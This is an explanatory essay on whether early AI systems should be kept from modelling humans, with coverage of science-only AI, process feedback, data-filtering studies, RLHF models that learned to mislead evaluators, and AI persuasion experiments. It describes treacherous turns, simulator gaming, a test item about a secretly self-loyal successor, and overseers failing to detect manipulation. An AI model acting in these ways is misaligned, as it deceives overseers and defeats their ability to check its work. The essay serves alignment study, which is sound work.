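Garrabrant saw a possible way to soften the choice. Good decision-making might have a core that isn't specifically human, which people can use but can't write down as code. They might then pass it on by following strict procedures that reveal little about themselves. He thought amplification, done as it should be, would work almost as well with "well-intentioned aliens" in place of the human experts. This is easiest to imagine for physics. For a social problem the system would need facts about people, and he got stuck when he tried to explain how the experts could keep those facts separate. He also conceded that the experts have to oversee the system whatever the task, and that this oversight would bring much of human nature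 back in.

### Why a small chance might be enough

Garrabrant's case for working on such systems rests on three possibilities. Developers may be able to build a highly capable system that does science without modelling people. That system may be safer than one that learns to reason from people. And science alone may be enough to "save the world", by which he meant getting humanity safely past the arrival of very powerful AI. He gave moderate probability to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability to the claim that they could save the world.

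Some evidence suggests that such systems are possible, at least for narrow tasks. A program can learn to play Go by playing against itself, and Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a system that already does superhuman scientific work on a problem that doesn't involve people. Garrabrant imagined extending this to problems that a computer could in principle solve by brute force, such as mathematical questions or experiments in a simulated physical world. He said he did not know how to get from there to, for example, reliable brain scanning.

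Brain scanning came up as a way for a science-only AI to help with more than science. If the AI produced the scanners and enough computing power, people could run copies of human minds and have them do the careful thinking that amplification tries to approximate with trained models. Garrabrant thought the copies would be much safer than the approximation. He called one version of the plan, in which Jupiter becomes a supercomputer, "silly" and used it only to show that the idea is coherent. That version is also hard to reconcile with his earlier concerns, because it would deliberately create vast numbers of simulated minds that might be able to suffer.

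Garrabrant agreed that three uncertain claims are unlikely to all be true, but he still thought the probability high enough to deserve a lot of attention. To see why someone might think so, give the claims invented chances of 50, 50 and 10 per cent, each assuming that the claims before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then 2.5 per cent. If ordinary alignment research has only a 10 per cent chance of success, an independent second route with a 2.5 per cent chance raises the total by about 2.25 points, or more than a fifth. If ordinary research has an 80 per cent chance, it adds half a point. The calculation assumes that nobody leaves the first route to work on the second.

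Garrabrant said he knew of basically no plan that was likely to work, which puts him close to the pessimistic end of this range. He also stressed how few people worked on the alternative. Shah thought amplification was far more likely to succeed and would have put resources into it. They largely agreed that systems without human models would probably not be enough, and their conclusions differed mainly because they disagreed about how well the alternatives would do.

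The approach could also fail if a system can't do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents in general, meaning things that have goals and make choices. Garrabrant thought this less frightening than reasoning about humans, but still frightening. An audience member pointed out that an AI that understands agents might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. Garrabrant didn't know which parts of agency every capable system must have, and said that if certain parts were unavoidable, "it really dooms a lot of plans".

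The proposal is for early systems, which would do useful work while people learned how to build systems they could trust with knowledge about humans. He did not want AI to remain ignorant of people forever, because, he said, human values have to get into the future at some point.

### Science-only AI and the behaviorist genie

The design that Garrabrant and Shah called STEM AI follows this idea closely. Developers train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which partly reveal what happens inside a model, to check that it is not reasoning about anything else. A model without detailed information about people should be much worse at tricking them.

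Restricting a model's subject matter isn't enough, because a model that reasons only about engineering might still design another model that reasons about everything. Developers would also have to ensure either that the system contains no internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or that any such process looks no further than its immediate step. Limiting what the model knows about people may make both easier, because a model that has to represent agents is more likely to become an agent itself.

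This restriction rules out every use that depends on understanding people. The remaining uses, such as developing new medicines and materials, could still be enormously valuable, and whoever controlled such a system might gain enough of a lead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The most serious loss is help with alignment itself. Many researchers hope to use early AI systems to align later ones, and a system that must not think about people can't work out how to align AI with them. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology, including AI technology, without making the resulting AI any more likely to be aligned. Directing the system towards brain emulation could reduce this problem, but it's unclear whether that would work.

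Yudkowsky's version allows a little more knowledge of people. His *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the technical reference website Arbital, describes an AI that can understand materials and machines in unlimited detail but can model minds only in ways its designers have approved. "Genie" is Bostrom's word for an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, and "behaviorist" refers to the school of psychologists who avoided discussing mental states. Designers might allow a somewhat richer model of the programmers, so that the genie understands some of their intentions but not enough to manipulate them.

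The genie would also know little about its own mind, which should make self-improvement harder, and it would not try to predict distant superintelligences. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a list of design principles from Yudkowsky's fiction, explains the concern about distant minds. An AI might suspect that hostile aliens are simulating it and will punish it unless it obeys them, or an accurate model of a hostile mind might do damage from inside the AI. The minds it models might also suffer. A principle called "domaining" goes further and would have the AI learn only what its task requires and keep its subjects apart, so that it never thinks about its operators while designing a machine part.

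The same list includes making the AI think in concepts close to those of its operators, so that they can inspect its plans without relying on its explanations. This is in tension with keeping the AI ignorant of people, because concepts that suit human minds must contain some information about those minds. A designer may therefore have to choose between an AI that knows less about people and one that people can understand.

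Yudkowsky calls the behaviorist genie's limits "a very severe restriction". They would block several obvious ways to study how intelligence works and to learn what people value, even just enough to understand a command. Developers would also have to solve most of the ordinary problem of building an AI that accepts correction. He still thinks the design is one of the few whose limits make it safer to build without making it too weak for a pivotal act.

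Nobody knows how to enforce the limits. One possibility is a system that detects when a problem is about to become one about minds and switches to an approved model. It would need a reliable test of whether a computation is a person, one that leaves no loopholes but doesn't rule out so many harmless computations that the AI could not function. It would also have to detect when it is modelling a person indirectly, through something that people have affected. The other possibility is an AI that cannot improve itself and has a known, fixed algorithm, with human monitors approving each new subject. If it tried to open a new subject involving people once a second, the monitors would get more than 86,000 requests a day.

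Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, commented under Arbital's entry that the idea was not worth thinking about until researchers ran out of urgent problems. He said he would be shocked if people accepted "such a massive efficacy hit for the sake of safety", and he doubted that it would make alignment much easier. He thought a system that is under control until it starts thinking about people has a frightening flaw that will probably cause trouble in some other way.

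Christiano's objection that such systems would be less useful applies to any developer with competitors. His other objection is weaker against a worst-case measure. Trouble that has nothing to do with people could still kill everyone, but it is less likely to involve deliberately tormenting them, and someone worried about outcomes worse than extinction wants to reduce the risk of torment. His doubt still holds when the goal is to prevent alignment failure in the first place.

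### A setting to fix early

Kumar and Garrabrant call the decision about human models a "configuration bit", a yes-or-no choice that developers should probably make when they first conceive of an approach. They say developers should model humans either very well or not at all, depending on whether human modelling is a good idea. A crude human model could be detailed enough to help a system deceive people but too inaccurate to help it serve them.

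Developers also have a practical reason to decide early whether a system should know about people, because they choose its training data before there is anything to examine. An AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to acquire models of people than one that learns from human text and video. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human text, so a company that wanted a system ignorant of people would have to change its methods from the start.

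The decision to keep early systems from modelling people also determines which safety research to pursue. In 2019, almost all practical proposals for making advanced AI safe, including amplification and debate, involved human modelling, and most of the work that avoided it was theoretical. The practical alternatives Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind include secure containment and measures of a system's side effects that do not depend on human judgement.

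Some people would limit an AI's understanding of people without eliminating it. A reader of Bensinger's transcript wondered about an AI with the social understanding of a five-year-old and unlimited skill at physical tasks, and Yudkowsky's approved models of minds are a similar compromise. Whether any partial limit is safe depends on how much an AI must understand people before it can manipulate them, which nobody in the discussion claimed to know. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a system with no human models would be difficult to use and instruct and might perform worse, and that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them.

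## The view that leaving people out costs too much

Kumar and Garrabrant end *Thoughts on Human Models* with four difficulties in their proposal, and Rohin Shah's case against it builds on them. He thinks a system that knows little about people would be so much less useful and so much harder to oversee that most developers could not accept the loss, and that trying would not make them safer.

### Four difficulties the proposal's authors concede

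It is hard to find a worthwhile use for an AI that knows nothing about people. Suppose developers have one that proves theorems or builds materials atom by atom. Access to it would make people very powerful, whether everyone had it or only a few, but Kumar and Garrabrant do not think it obvious that the resulting future would reflect human values. At Garrabrant's 2021 conversation with Shah, which Bensinger transcribed, Steve Byrnes said from the audience that an AI unable to deal with people seemed uncompetitive, and also seemed unable either to take over the world or to help much with alignment. He found brain scanning a helpful suggestion but wasn't fully convinced, and asked for another. Garrabrant said he had no good story in terms of today's physics.

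Tasks also leak information about the people who set them. A transit network is for human passengers, so it is hard to describe the task without describing them a little. Puzzles are more abstract, but they still contain traces of their designers, especially if a designer chose the puzzle because it resembles some human problem. Shah had worked on how an AI could infer human preferences from its surroundings. For example, a fragile vase standing unbroken in a busy room is evidence that people have been walking around it.

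Avoiding human judgement also makes the task harder to state, because developers have to write down exactly what they want and usually leave something out. They might ask for the transport network with the shortest average journey within a fixed budget. A system that optimised only for this could leave the outlying districts unserved, because few people live there and serving them barely changes the average. The developers would notice and add a rule about outlying districts, then another about noise at night. Each correction tells the system more about people, so the developers put back by hand some of the information they had kept out of training.

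Finally, a developer who leaves people out may fall behind rivals who don't. Modelling people may be the best way to do some tasks well, even when the instructions are clear. Developers may also want to copy certain human ways of thinking, and these could carry information about human preferences that nobody can separate out. The clearest case is working with people. Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll tested this in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which players must coordinate. They found that even a naive model of human players made an AI a significantly better partner than training against copies of itself (Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"*, 2019).

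### Counting in bits

Shah made his main objection in comments under the 2019 post, and two years later he said he stood by them. He argues that a system with less information about what people want is less useful. People want only a few of the many things a system could do, and each bit of information about what they want halves the set of behaviours that remain possible.

Suppose a system has 1,024 possible behaviours, all equally likely, and people want one of them. Picking out the right one takes 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2 multiplied by itself ten times. Now suppose the developers refuse to give the system any information about people and rely on a low-impact rule, which forbids large side effects. If the rule excludes three quarters of the behaviours, it supplies 2 bits. That leaves 256 behaviours, and the developers are still 8 bits short. If the wanted behaviour is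 among those 256, a system choosing at random has a 1 in 256 chance of picking it.

A stricter low-impact rule wouldn't help much. It would exclude dangerous behaviours but not useless ones, so a system that does nothing would satisfy it perfectly.

The missing bits can come from a test of success instead of a model of people. The rules of Go are short, but the requirement to win under them excludes almost every way of playing. By Shah's measure, that requirement supplies an enormous number of bits, and hardly any of them concern human psychology. This depends on whether people can write down such a test. They can for the shape of a protein, because a laboratory can check a prediction against the real molecule. They can in part for a city's transit, and hardly at all for a wedding speech or a truce between two quarrelling ministries. Shah's argument is therefore very strong for some kinds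 of work and rather weak for others, including most of the science that Garrabrant had in mind.

Shah also has a reply for science. He said in 2021 that developers get a corresponding speed-up for every bit of good decision-making they specify. He called amplification the extreme case, because its human experts supply a very large number of bits. Without those bits, the system has to discover how to reason through something like evolution. Shah would have bet against getting good scientific reasoning in general that way, although he accepted that the protein program AlphaFold shows it can be done for particular problems.

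Garrabrant wasn't sure an AI system could learn that much from studying people. He thought people's ideas about how one ought to make decisions might be nearly as useful a source as their actual decisions, and developers can use those ideas without letting the system study anyone. Shah disagreed but said he wouldn't bet confidently either way.

### Who could afford the sacrifice

A developer who builds the less useful system falls behind one who doesn't. Shah concluded that the sacrifice is workable only if strong global coordination gets everyone to accept the same handicap, or if a single developer is so far ahead that it can accept the handicap and still lead. Otherwise the AI that matters most is likely to be one whose makers let it learn about people, and the cautious developer has weakened its own system without making the world much safer.

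Neither situation existed in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies had stated that the world lacks the tools to slow progress together. By December, the companies in a White House accord had agreed on dates for internal controls and outside auditors, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

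Companies will still bear some loss alone. In the same passage, Amodei announces that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. But a delay ends when training starts, while a system ignorant of people stays less useful for as long as its developer keeps it that way.

Shah's strategic argument would fail if science alone could put somebody far ahead. Ben Pace, who was putting the audience's questions, thought this was possible. He said he could tell various stories in which a person who invented nuclear weapons around 1800 used the technology to gain a strategic advantage, and not only as a weapon. Shah found such stories hard to make work unless the inventor was already a big power. He would have bet against science-only systems being enough, though he thought 99 per cent confidence was probably a bit too high. Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out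 that whoever gained control of the world would still need to make AI safe.

A reader of the transcript complained that the two men had ignored commercial incentives, and asked why any company would use these methods when others gave better results faster and more cheaply. Shah answered that they both knew about the incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He imagined Garrabrant would say that we are "doomed-by-default", so any plan has to include some hard step. That seems to describe Garrabrant's position correctly. Commercial incentives make the proposal very hard to carry out, but that counts against it only if some easier plan has a decent chance of working.

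### What process feedback teaches the system

Shah began the 2021 conversation by saying that human modelling is a matter of degree. He imagined a scale from 0 to 10 and claimed that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task, and much less on the source of its training feedback. On this view, developers could use amplification to build an extremely capable physics system that knows little about people, but a system that sells insurance would have to understand customers no matter how they trained it.

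Garrabrant answered that the experts in amplification must also oversee the system, whatever its task, and Shah restated this in terms of results and process. Suppose a system designs bridges. Feedback on results could come from a simulator that loads each bridge until it collapses, without any human judgment. For process feedback, an engineer reads the system's reasoning, marks one assumption as careless, lets a shortcut pass, and complains that she can't follow the next page. After thousands of such judgments, the system may have learned what she tends to notice, what she overlooks, and what kind of explanation reassures her.

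Shah's argument assumes that there is no single correct way to grade reasoning that is independent of humans. He treated this as a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. If such a standard existed, a grader's marks might reveal only that standard. Without one, feedback on a system's reasoning necessarily contains a good deal of information about people, and the system will learn it.

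He guessed that process feedback multiplies the human information in a physics system by ten, and said at once that he had made up the number. For sales or marketing, he guessed an increase of about 1 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that a physics task reveals 5 units of information about people and a marketing task reveals 10,000. With process feedback, the physics system ends up with 50 units and the marketing system with 10,100. The task still matters far more, as Shah claimed, since the marketing system has about 200 times as much information about people. But 45 of the physics system's 50 units came from its overseers, so a developer who wants to keep such information out of a physics system would find that most of the leakage comes from the people checking it.

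Shah acknowledged towards the end that he had not appreciated this at the start and had been making a stronger claim. It made him a little more interested in Garrabrant's proposal, because process feedback might be introducing unnecessary risks. Overall, he still would not put resources into the proposal.

### Why Shah would still keep the overseers

Developers can do without process feedback by telling the human experts in amplification to record only their results, or by replacing them with a program that scores results automatically. Shah agreed that this defeats much of the purpose. Debate, for instance, would become a two-player game with a winner, much like the board games that the program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Both men expected that the people most excited about amplification and debate would not be enthusiastic about these versions.

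A system rewarded only for results can reach them in any way that works. A system that designs bridges, for example, might find an error in the simulator and produce bridges that stand up only in simulation. An engineer who reads its reasoning has a chance of noticing before construction starts. Shah described what might go on inside a system that never gets such feedback as "wild".

He argued that the leak is acceptable because, although the system will learn some things about people, oversight will be good enough to keep it from manipulating them. He thought developers could do more than read its reasoning. They could search for situations in which it misbehaves and train it on those, look inside the network for something like a concept of deception, or work out what the system would have done in other circumstances and whether that would have been bad. He was also somewhat optimistic,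 with many caveats, that training usually produces the behaviour its designers intended.

Shah's view also depended on how capable the system is. He mostly accepted that ignorance of people makes a system safer if it is only somewhat smarter than they are. For example, he agreed that an AI must understand its makers to carry out a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat them. At much higher capability, he was far more afraid of the science-only system. If it had goals, it would probably want resources, which would give it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly and then turn on them. With amplification, developers could at least hope that by then the system was really trying to do what they wanted. Shah did not insist on the point, because he was content to postpone the problem of the most powerful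 systems.

Neither of them was discussing outcomes worse than extinction, and oversight could look worse to someone who mainly wants to prevent those. In another invented example, a system without process feedback has a 40 per cent chance of failing disastrously, and one failure in 1,000 is worse than extinction, so the chance of a worst outcome is 0.04 per cent. Process feedback might cut the chance of failure to 20 per cent. But if the system's knowledge of people made three failures in 1,000 worse than extinction, the chance of a worst outcome would rise to 0.06 per cent. If that share rose only to 1.5 in 1,000, the chance would fall to 0.03 per cent, and process feedback would reduce both risks. Oversight reduces the worst outcomes only if it cuts the failure rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of failures that are worse than extinction. Nobody has measured either factor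 for advanced AI, so Shah's reasoning is most persuasive to people whose main fear is extinction.

### What Shah grants, and where the two men part

Shah does think developers should push AI towards tasks that need little understanding of people, such as physics and engineering, before tasks like sales and marketing. He also found it plausible that nobody should build systems for work that comes close to manipulating people. He considered this roughly independent of technical research, at least at the time. A company could act on it by deciding what to sell, without needing new ways to train or inspect its systems.

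This would require the company to give up much less than Garrabrant's proposal would. It would lose its sales assistants and advertising tools, and the income from them, but it could keep its training methods and its overseers. It would also get less protection against the worst outcomes, because a language model that does only physics usually still has what it learned about people from its training text. Changing the task but not the training data removes some of the occasions for harm but little of the knowledge that could be used to cause it.

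Shah's preference for this milder step fits his general attitude of making AI development safer while leaving its course mostly alone. Garrabrant objected that his own proposal was closer to what developers would have done if nobody had worried about safety, because they would just have set machines to solving problems. Shah thought they would have turned to human feedback anyway, since it is much easier than writing down a rule for scoring behaviour. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right.

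Shah was somewhat more doubtful than Garrabrant that a science-only system is feasible, would be much safer and would be enough, but he said the difference was small. Yet he also said that the plan built on amplification seemed "many orders of magnitude" more likely to work than the science-only plan, and that by "many" he meant more than two, a factor of over 100. If amplification had a 50 per cent chance of working, the science-only plan would have less than a 0.5 per cent chance. Shah wanted to back a plan that was likely to work and could cut the risk in half. Garrabrant knew of no such plan and was drawn to approaches whose risks nobody yet understood, because those risks might turn out to be smaller.

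Near the end of the discussion, Garrabrant suggested that "optimist" and "pessimist" about AI safety were too broad as labels for the two of them. He thought they disagreed about transparency, which he used loosely to mean everything that lets people oversee a system. Shah agreed, in that sense of the word, and added that he was also more hopeful about what systems learn from training. Shah expected overseers to be able to stop a system that understands them from manipulating them. Garrabrant expected that they wouldn't be able to tell whether it was manipulating them. The facilitator, Eli Tyre, offered them the chance to debate this, but they took audience questions instead.

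## Evidence on ability and oversight when knowledge is withheld

In 2021, Garrabrant and Shah argued about how much an AI loses by knowing little about people, relying on AlphaFold, some board games and their own guesses. Researchers have since trained language models with deliberate gaps in their knowledge and measured what else the models lost. Most wanted to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons, and none seems to have left out people as a subject. Their results still give a rough idea of how much ability a model loses when knowledge is withheld. Other experiments bear on whether people can reliably check a system that has learned what they approve of.

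### Taking one subject out

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. Developers can filter out documents before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They wanted the models to know ordinary biology but not the specialised facts that might help someone build a weapon. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained two or more terms from a technical blocklist, about 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens in total.

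The standard test of weapons-related biology is a poor measure of ignorance because it is multiple choice, and always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore made harder versions, including one in which the models rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on questions about law, history, everyday physics and many other subjects. A more elaborate version of the filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training did.

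Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They filtered individual tokens because discarding a harmless article over a few medical sentences wastes the rest of it. Their largest models scored around chance on medical exams from India and the United States, and lost a little in biology and nothing noticeable in other subjects. On medical text, they did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. This gap widened as the models grew, so larger models didn't make up for the missing medical knowledge by inferring it from the rest of their training data.

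The small loss in biology matters most to anyone who wants to withhold knowledge of people. Filtering out medicine hurt a closely related subject, and the subjects related to medicine are easy to identify. Most subjects outside mathematics and the physical sciences are related to people, so withholding that knowledge could cause losses in many more of them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the effect of filtering one field on ability in another as an open question.

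### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach their filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The missing knowledge may not be the only reason for the difference. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that the speed of relearning also depends on how the network's internal numbers are scaled, which is unrelated to what the network knows.

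In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved only about 36 per cent as much as unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. Retraining the largest filtered model on the missing sequences restored its performance for at most 80 dollars of computing. The team estimates that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars.

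O'Brien and colleagues foresaw that the computing needed for retraining would be cheap and put more hope in the scarcity of the data. The biology text they used for retraining, together with its tests, cost over 200,000 dollars to make. *DETER* (2026) uses the excluded text during pretraining to make the model harder to retrain, instead of discarding it. Scarcity offers no protection when the withheld subject is people, because text about people is free and more plentiful than text about anything else.

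For an AI that is meant to stay ignorant of people, the developer's own next training step is a greater threat to that ignorance than a hostile outsider with a copy of the model. After pretraining, developers teach a model to follow instructions by training it on conversations between users and an assistant. One fairly small academic version used about 4 billion tokens, roughly 13 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own filter. Many of those conversations are about science or programming, but every one shows what a person asked for and which answer somebody thought suitable.

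The model can also get the missing facts from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models answered well, because filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. A system that serves the public would constantly receive facts about people this way, since users describe themselves when they ask for help.

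### Facts and habits

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering had worked for biology but had given disappointing results when other teams used it against toxic language. They suspect that it suits precise knowledge, which a model gets from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can show without any particular knowledge. Filtering also has limits for images. According to *No Safe Dose* (2026), removing unsafe pictures from an image generator's training data had no measurable effect on quality, but even with none left, about 17 per cent of one model's outputs counted as unsafe. That rose to 25 per cent after ordinary further training meant to make its pictures more attractive. A generator can presumably assemble an unsafe picture out of harmless parts.

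An understanding of people seems closer to the toxic language than to the biology. A filter could catch facts such as the findings of psychology, but most of this understanding lies in how people tell stories, argue, apologise and explain things to one another, which runs through nearly all writing. Models can also learn from scraps. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, acquired basic French although its training documents were in English, because some of them quoted a sentence or two of French.

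Text about AI is the closest thing to text about minds that anyone has removed on a large scale. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used the same 6.9-billion-parameter design and filtered most discussion of AI out of the pretraining data, including hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, but kept basic facts about AI. The filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the data. They gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering one aligned and one misaligned choice. In one question, an AI designing its own successor can make it loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

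On questions drawn from articles, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. On those drawn from textbooks, the figures were 40 and 22 per cent. Withholding this knowledge therefore made the models somewhat better aligned on these questions, and it reduced their ability very little. After further training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 across seven tests of ability and the unfiltered one 0.49, with the largest drop on a test of how well models handle individual letters. Each run was so expensive that the team trained every model only once, so the 0.01 difference in the averages may be due to chance.

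Adding knowledge worked far better than removing it. The team left the training text unfiltered and mixed in invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face the same kinds of temptation and behave well. Misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 per cent, and from 40 to 6 per cent on the textbook questions, which had no matching documents. Adding the documents lowered average ability by up to four points, more than filtering did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had seen no examples of an AI in a high-stakes situation and so had not learned how a good one should act.

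These were small models answering two-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option may not act on it in a long task with tools. Still, while Yudkowsky wanted his genie to know little about its own mind, the experiment suggests that developers may gain more by choosing what an AI reads about AI than by keeping the subject out.

### What nobody has removed

Developers already filter some text about people, but not to keep models ignorant of them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of Beam, a current general-purpose model, scrubbed sensitive personal information from all the pretraining data. This protects individuals without changing the model's understanding of people in general. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, found that filters meant to remove harmful text also reduce the amount of text about groups that already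 suffer discrimination. Such filters leave a model with a patchier picture of people, the halfway state that Kumar and Garrabrant advised against.

Removing people from the text would first require deciding which text is about people. Anthropic faced a practical problem with a much narrower subject, information about weapons of mass destruction. Its most accurate classifier, which used the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost too much to run over the whole pretraining collection, so the company used a smaller and slightly less accurate one. Labeling text about people would also be expensive, and it would be hard to decide what to label, since a repair manual mentions the person holding the spanner and an article on bridge design mentions the people who will cross.

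Some newer methods tolerate mistakes in the labels. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Jones and Anil (2025) trained a model on English Wikipedia so that text about biology changed only a set of removable parameters. With imperfect labels, this gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology knowledge and keeping the rest. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects in a single training run. Its models, of up to 5 billion parameters, closely match models trained separately on filtered data. In principle, a developer could put knowledge of people in a removable part and take it out for scientific work. That would weaken Shah's objection about usefulness, because the same run would also produce a model that understands customers. But the developer would still have a system that understands people, and its risks would return if somebody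 put the part back.

### Systems that never read human text

Some systems are trained without human text. AlphaZero learned from only the rules of its games, and AlphaFold learned from protein sequences and laboratory-measured structures. Maiwald and colleagues trained models on about 315 billion tokens of protein data, with no language, and the models improved steadily with size. A system can therefore be highly capable with practically no model of humans, provided that the task is narrow and the data or the rules determine what counts as success.

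Reinforcement learning on checkable answers looks like a way to carry this over to general reasoning, but the models trained this way have already read human text. The developer gives a model problems in mathematics or programming and rewards it when a program confirms the answer, without asking a person for an opinion. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned in 2025 to reason at length from such rewards without any human demonstrations, began as a model pretrained on ordinary text. Beam was also pretrained before its reinforcement learning. Rathi and Radford describe frontier language models as pretrained on enormous amounts of text, and that remains true of today's leading general systems.

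The narrow version of the 2019 proposal works, and scientists use it every day, but it lacks the general reasoning that Garrabrant's plan depends on. A general version would need either a system that learns to reason from puzzles and simulations alone, which nobody has built at anything like the level of current models, or a collection of text with the information about people removed. The filtering experiments show that a model can lose 8 or 9 per cent of its training text with hardly any damage. Removing the information about people would probably mean removing most of the text, and the experiments can't show what that would do.

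An experiment could better estimate how withholding knowledge about people affects scientific ability. Researchers would train three models of the same size on the same number of tokens: one on ordinary text, one on only mathematics, code and physical science, and one on the same scientific text after a filter had cut every passage about what people think, want or do. They would compare the models on unseen engineering and science problems, and test how well each predicts people's choices to check that the filter had made a difference. Tice and colleagues report that one of their runs took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a widely used AI chip. At the 4 dollars an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, each model would cost about 80,000 dollars. Repeating the experiment at several model sizes would show whether any gap in scientific ability narrows or widens with scale.

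### Rewards for approval

A model that learns from people's ratings might learn to get good ratings dishonestly, and this has already happened in small experiments. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained this way on reading questions and programming problems learned to persuade human evaluators even when their answers were wrong, though nobody had asked them to deceive anyone. Kumar and Garrabrant had predicted this effect for a system that can aim at its judges' approval.

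A follow-up experiment in the same work, which is more relevant to withheld knowledge, replaced the imperfect reward with a perfect one. Models got credit for an answer only if it was correct, and for a program only if it passed every test. They were correct more often, but people's approval of their work rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the reward gave the models no incentive to explain their answers well, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure.

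When a developer stops rewarding a system for winning approval, people are therefore less likely to accept its wrong answers, but they also can't recognise many of its right ones. Kumar and Garrabrant worried little about good designs that the judges reject, but if there are many, much of the system's ability goes unused.

The experiment also separates a model's knowledge of people from its incentive to mislead them, which the 2019 argument did not distinguish. Both kinds of model began with whatever they had learned about people from human text, and the misleading behaviour came from the reward. Where a program can check a task's answers, developers may therefore have an easier way to get some of the benefit that Kumar and Garrabrant expected from keeping models ignorant of people, which is never to reward a model for pleasing its judges. The result doesn't show what a much more capable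 system would do with its knowledge of people if it had some other reason to mislead them.

### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well current models can change people's minds when instructed to, using 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included ordinary online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and professional fundraisers. Cash prizes gave the human persuaders reason to try hard.

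The AI systems shifted opinions more than any human group did, and they beat the debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. No individual human had a higher estimated effect than the AI average. In a separate test with real money, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence on average, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

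The AI's advantage seems to have come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them, and across all the groups the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well. Accuracy mattered little, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

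If persuasion depends mainly on volume, keeping a system ignorant of people might reduce its power less than expected. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes earlier work consistent with this, in which rich factual content mattered more than tailoring messages to the individual. Other researchers have found that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile do persuade better, so the question is unresolved. All the AI systems in the experiment had also learned from human text, and choosing 37 claims that will impress a stranger takes some idea of what impresses people, even if the system never studies that particular stranger.

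Limiting the length and speed of a system's replies also sacrifices far less than withholding knowledge from it. An overseer could allow a system 50 words and a minute and a half per reply when it defends its own work, and lose only some convenience. This precaution might not work against a system that chose its 50 words very carefully.

The participants were strangers, not overseers, chatting for about a quarter of an hour on topics where no answer could be marked right or wrong, and they had nothing at stake in catching an error. An engineer checking an AI's design can take a day over it, run her own calculations and ask a colleague. She would also know more than the participants did, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points against 7.0). The average shift in opinion shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the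 following 5 to 10 months, but this isn't reassuring about an overseer, because her approval takes effect on the day she gives it.

### What feedback on reasoning catches

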